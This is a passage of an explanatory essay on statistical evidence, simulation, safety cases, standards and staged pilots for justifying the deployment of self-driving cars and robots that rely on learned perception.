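All these calculations assume that the same system drives every mile, in conditions like those it will meet later. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) lists two common ways road tests break this assumption: developers change the software partway through, and they drive mostly easy miles.

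Suppose an operator updates its software every 20 million miles and counts only miles driven with the current version. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. If the update only changed how the car parks, at least some of the earlier miles should still count. Counting all of them is too generous, because a change can have unexpected effects, as when an update led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

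A fleet's total mileage can also hide how little evidence there is for safety in difficult conditions. If heavy rain accounts for 1 per cent of driving, a fleet with 275 million miles has driven only 2.75 million of them in heavy rain. If no deaths occurred in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate in heavy rain is about 109 per 100 million miles, 100 times the bound for driving as a whole. If the fleet has always parked when it rains, its record provides no bound for rain.

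Cars with the same software also share errors, so their miles aren't fully independent and count for less than the total suggests.

### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator's errors can bias the results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes a method called SureSim, which uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The researchers run each real trial again in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and compute

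estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of all simulated trials. In the paired trials, it succeeds 75 per cent of the time in simulation and 65 per cent in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 10 points, so the estimate of real success is 70 per cent. SureSim also gives the estimate a confidence interval that stays valid with few real trials.

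The researchers tested SureSim with a robot arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One model had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, plus 700 simulated ones, the 90 per cent confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to get an interval that narrow than the researchers would have needed without simulation. For a version of π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20 per cent.

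SureSim didn't help when the researchers left out the starting position that π0 found hardest. The arm then succeeded so consistently that the simulator couldn't predict the small remaining differences, and the correlation fell to about −0.05. Simulation helps only if

variance of (real − simulated) < variance of real

If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation has to be above 0.5 for simulation to help, however many simulations are run. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, SureSim reached its narrowest interval within 5,000, because the 60 pairs of real and simulated scores limited how precisely it could correct the simulator.

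The guarantee also requires that the paired and the extra simulated trials come from the same population. No large collection of real objects with matching models existed, so the researchers took the extra objects in the experiment from a separate library of 3D models, which they filtered to resemble the real ones. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately.

A saving of a quarter helps estimate average performance but does little to rule out rare accidents. A robot's real failure rate can't exceed its simulated failure rate plus the rate of failures that occur only in reality. If 60 paired simulated and real runs show no real-only failures, the upper bound on the rate of those failures is 3/60, or 5 per cent, and a million simulated runs without failure would not lower it.

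Developers can instead assume a limit on the sim-to-real gap. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* gives formulas for how confidence in a simulated result changes with the size of the gap. In the simplest case, 300,000 simulated runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.001 per cent. If the probabilities of real outcomes could differ from the simulated ones by up to 1 percentage point, the bound for the real robot is just over 1 per cent. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about how well the simulator matches reality, and only real trials can reduce it.

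### Starting from earlier confidence

Developers know something about their cars before road tests begin. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accounts for this with a prior confidence θ, the probability before road testing that the car has met a very strict engineering goal, such as being 100 times safer than the average human driver. This confidence might come from simulation, verification of the car's safety systems, or the record of similar systems.

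A simplified calculation shows how much θ matters. Suppose that a car which misses the strict goal has a death rate of at least p, the human rate. After n miles without a death, the probability that it met the goal is approximately

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If θ is 50 per cent, this reaches 95 per cent after about 2.9/p miles, almost the same as under the 3/n rule. If θ is 90 per cent, it takes only 0.75/p miles, or about 69 million instead of 275 million. If θ is 10 per cent, it takes 5.1/p miles, or about 470 million.

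Earlier evidence can therefore replace about 200 million miles of driving, but only if the developer's 90 per cent confidence is justified and not just a feeling. Justifying it is hard for a learned predictor. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) notes that such components lack formal guarantees, which makes them difficult to certify.

### Safety cases

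A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It lets developers test parts of the argument separately, which can take far fewer trials than testing the whole claim at once.

Suppose the makers of a sidewalk robot want to show that it injures someone in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. Testing this directly would take 300,000 encounters without an injury. They could instead test two rates separately. Showing that the robot fails to detect a pedestrian in time in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes 3,000 encounters without such a failure. Showing that fewer than one in 100 of the resulting collisions causes an injury takes 300 crash tests with dummies, none of which would have injured a person. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in 100,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence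 that both hold.

The saving depends on how well the separate tests match. If the robot mostly misses toddlers but the developers tested with adult dummies, both sets of tests could be sound and the conclusion still wrong. The developers must also show that the robot stays within the conditions they tested. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a human operator used to be responsible for this, as when a pilot avoids a storm. A robot without an operator has to recognise the limits of its operational design domain itself and respond safely if an unexpected event pushes it outside them.

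Sinha and colleagues expect safety cases for general-purpose robots to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests, because testing safety in the real world is unsafe. They also want evaluation to continue after release and to weight failures by severity, so that dropping a kettle counts for more than dropping a sock.

### What standards and regulators require

Most cars have to meet engineering standards that predate learned perception. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software defect. Ranjbar and colleagues give its target for the most critical functions as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which would take 300 million hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate. The standard applies such targets to random hardware faults, which engineers can estimate from data on individual parts. They have no comparable way to estimate how often a network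 will miss a pedestrian, which can happen without any part malfunctioning.

ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, addresses this second problem. It covers hazards that arise from incomplete requirements or the technology's limits. A triggering condition is a situation that exposes such a weakness. An articulated bus was arguably one for a robotaxi that Koopman and Widen describe. The car detected the back half of the bus but ignored it, tracked only the front half, and drove into the bus.

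Under ISO 21448, developers search for triggering conditions and fix the weaknesses they find until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. The standard assumes that developers can find enough of these conditions before deployment. Koopman and Wagner doubt that they can if most of the danger comes from a very large number of rare conditions, because finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford.

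UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in April 2020, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle's total risk, not just individual hazards, and counts property damage as well as injuries. But the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it, so a complete case can still support a weak claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including on choosing and checking training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

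Other rules apply to robots in factories and homes. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, relies mainly on conventional safeguards such as protective stops, barriers, and limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch people. A robot can therefore comply without anyone having validated its object detector. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A network that detects people so that an arm can stop performs a safety function, while one that only decides which box to pick up normally doesn't. The wording leaves it unclear whether the requirement covers a network that no longer changes after training.

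In the US, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards and don't need federal approval before selling them. Koopman and Widen describe these standards as mainly tests of conventional safety features. NHTSA usually acts on automated driving after it finds a defect or a pattern of incidents. States can intervene earlier. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and it can restrict them later, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Because state rules differ, the same car may need more evidence in one state than in another.

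None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy for a pedestrian detector. They mostly require developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the developer and whoever reviews the argument must decide how much evidence is enough.

### Limiting harm instead of trusting the predictor

A robot can be safe with a predictor that nobody trusts if something else limits what an error can do. Speed is the simplest limit. A moving robot's energy is

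E = ½mv²

so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. A 60-kilogram sidewalk robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 68 joules. A two-tonne car at 43 mph carries about 370,000. Sinha and colleagues add that soft materials reduce the consequences of failures that software doesn't prevent. An independent checker can also block unsafe actions, as in certified control, where a small program demands physical evidence that the way is clear.

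This objection succeeds against any demand that developers validate every predictor before release. It fits the definition of trust as justified reliance, because a slow, soft robot relies very little on its predictor, so its developers need little evidence about the predictor. They instead need evidence about the speed limiter, the padding and the brakes, which is much easier to obtain.

Moving slowly and gently can prevent only harm that comes from force. It would not prevent the harm in two examples from Sinha and colleagues, in which a robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it, or leaves a blanket on a space heater.

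A checker may also share the predictor's blind spots. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, proposes that a car constantly predict what its sensors will detect next and treat a large error as a warning. He imagines a perception system that can't detect red cars. The system predicts no red cars and detects none, so the car gets no warning until it hits one, unless a red car hides something the system was tracking. Rushby therefore suggests adding a second perception system with a different design and different training data.

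If each of two perception systems misses one car in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same car once in a million. If they share a tenth of their errors, both miss it about once in 10,000. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure directly, developers would need 3 million trials in which the systems never both miss a car, so in practice they have to argue that the errors are independent. That argument is weak if both systems are networks trained on the same streets.

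Limits on movement can also cause harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* notes that overly cautious driving reduces mobility and makes the technology less useful. An overcautious car can also obstruct emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, though nobody definitively linked any of them to an injury.

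### Earning trust in stages

If developers can gather the evidence needed to justify deployment only by deploying the system, then requiring that evidence first would prevent deployment forever. Koopman and Wagner call this a cyclic dependency.

An illustrative test programme consists of 10 million road miles, 100 million miles of recorded data and 10 billion simulated miles. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recorded data and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the road tests. A car can pass the whole programme and still meet many kinds of rare event for the first time in service.

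Koopman and Wagner propose separating the expected risk from the uncertainty about it. Before release, developers must have good reason to expect the system to be acceptably safe, based on sound engineering and as much testing as is practical. Developers then start with small pilots, collect data, and expand as the uncertainty shrinks. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

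A pilot deployment limits the damage if a system is less safe than expected. If a car is actually twice as deadly as a human driver, a pilot of 100 million miles would cause about one extra death. If the same car immediately took over a tenth of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, it would cause about 3,300 extra deaths a year.

Near misses can provide evidence faster than injuries. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every injury, its operator can detect a dangerous pattern long before many people are hurt. Koopman and Wagner therefore want operators to investigate every incident, including near misses, instead of waiting for a clear trend in crashes. This works less well for missed detections, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record that it nearly hit her.

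Each stage of deployment also needs evidence from similar conditions, so a good record on city streets supports expanding to more city streets but not to freeways. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject releasing a car early and relying on updates to fix it, though operators may be tempted to do this. Pedestrians around a pilot program didn't volunteer for it, so someone other than the operator should have the power to stop it.

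Under these conditions, a weaker version of the argument for trust as a precondition still holds. Developers need enough evidence to justify the exposure at each stage and a way to detect promptly that they were wrong, but they don't need proof of long-run safety before the first public trip.

### The human alternative and the cost of delay

Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so keeping safer cars off the road also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how many. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect,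 and the cars save 580,000 lives.

In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, early release saved more lives than waiting in the long term, and in most of them it also did so in the near term. Part of this advantage depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more, so the advantage would shrink if developers could learn as much from simulation. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the research.

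The model is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but it assumes that everyone knows how safe the cars are when they go on sale. Confirming a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in *Driving to Safety*. Kalra acknowledges the problem and asks how anyone would know, before a car was widely used, that it had reached a given level of safety.

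Uncertainty about whether a system is safer than a human favours a pilot over immediate wide release. Suppose a new car is equally likely to be 50 per cent safer than a human driver or 30 per cent more dangerous. Releasing it everywhere immediately would reduce expected deaths by 10 per cent on the miles the cars would drive. If a pilot first shows which it is, and the operator withdraws the car if it is more dangerous, the expected reduction on those miles rises to 25 per cent. The pilot is therefore worth the delay unless it takes very long.

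A lower average risk can also leave some people worse off. Koopman and Widen write that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The area is one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, so the number doesn't show that the cars performed worse there, but its residents still bore more of the risk. Koopman and Widen also note that some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken public transport, which is much safer than driving. A robotaxi that is only as safe as a human driver puts these passengers at greater risk.

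Kalra warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. She thinks the right time for release is somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

Comparing robots with people supports early deployment much less strongly outside driving. People folding laundry at home almost never injure anybody, so delaying a laundry-folding robot by a year would lose people time and money but lead to hardly any deaths. But delaying a robot that searches collapsed buildings may well lead to deaths, and the people the robot could save might reasonably accept a predictor that nobody would yet allow near a child's bedroom.
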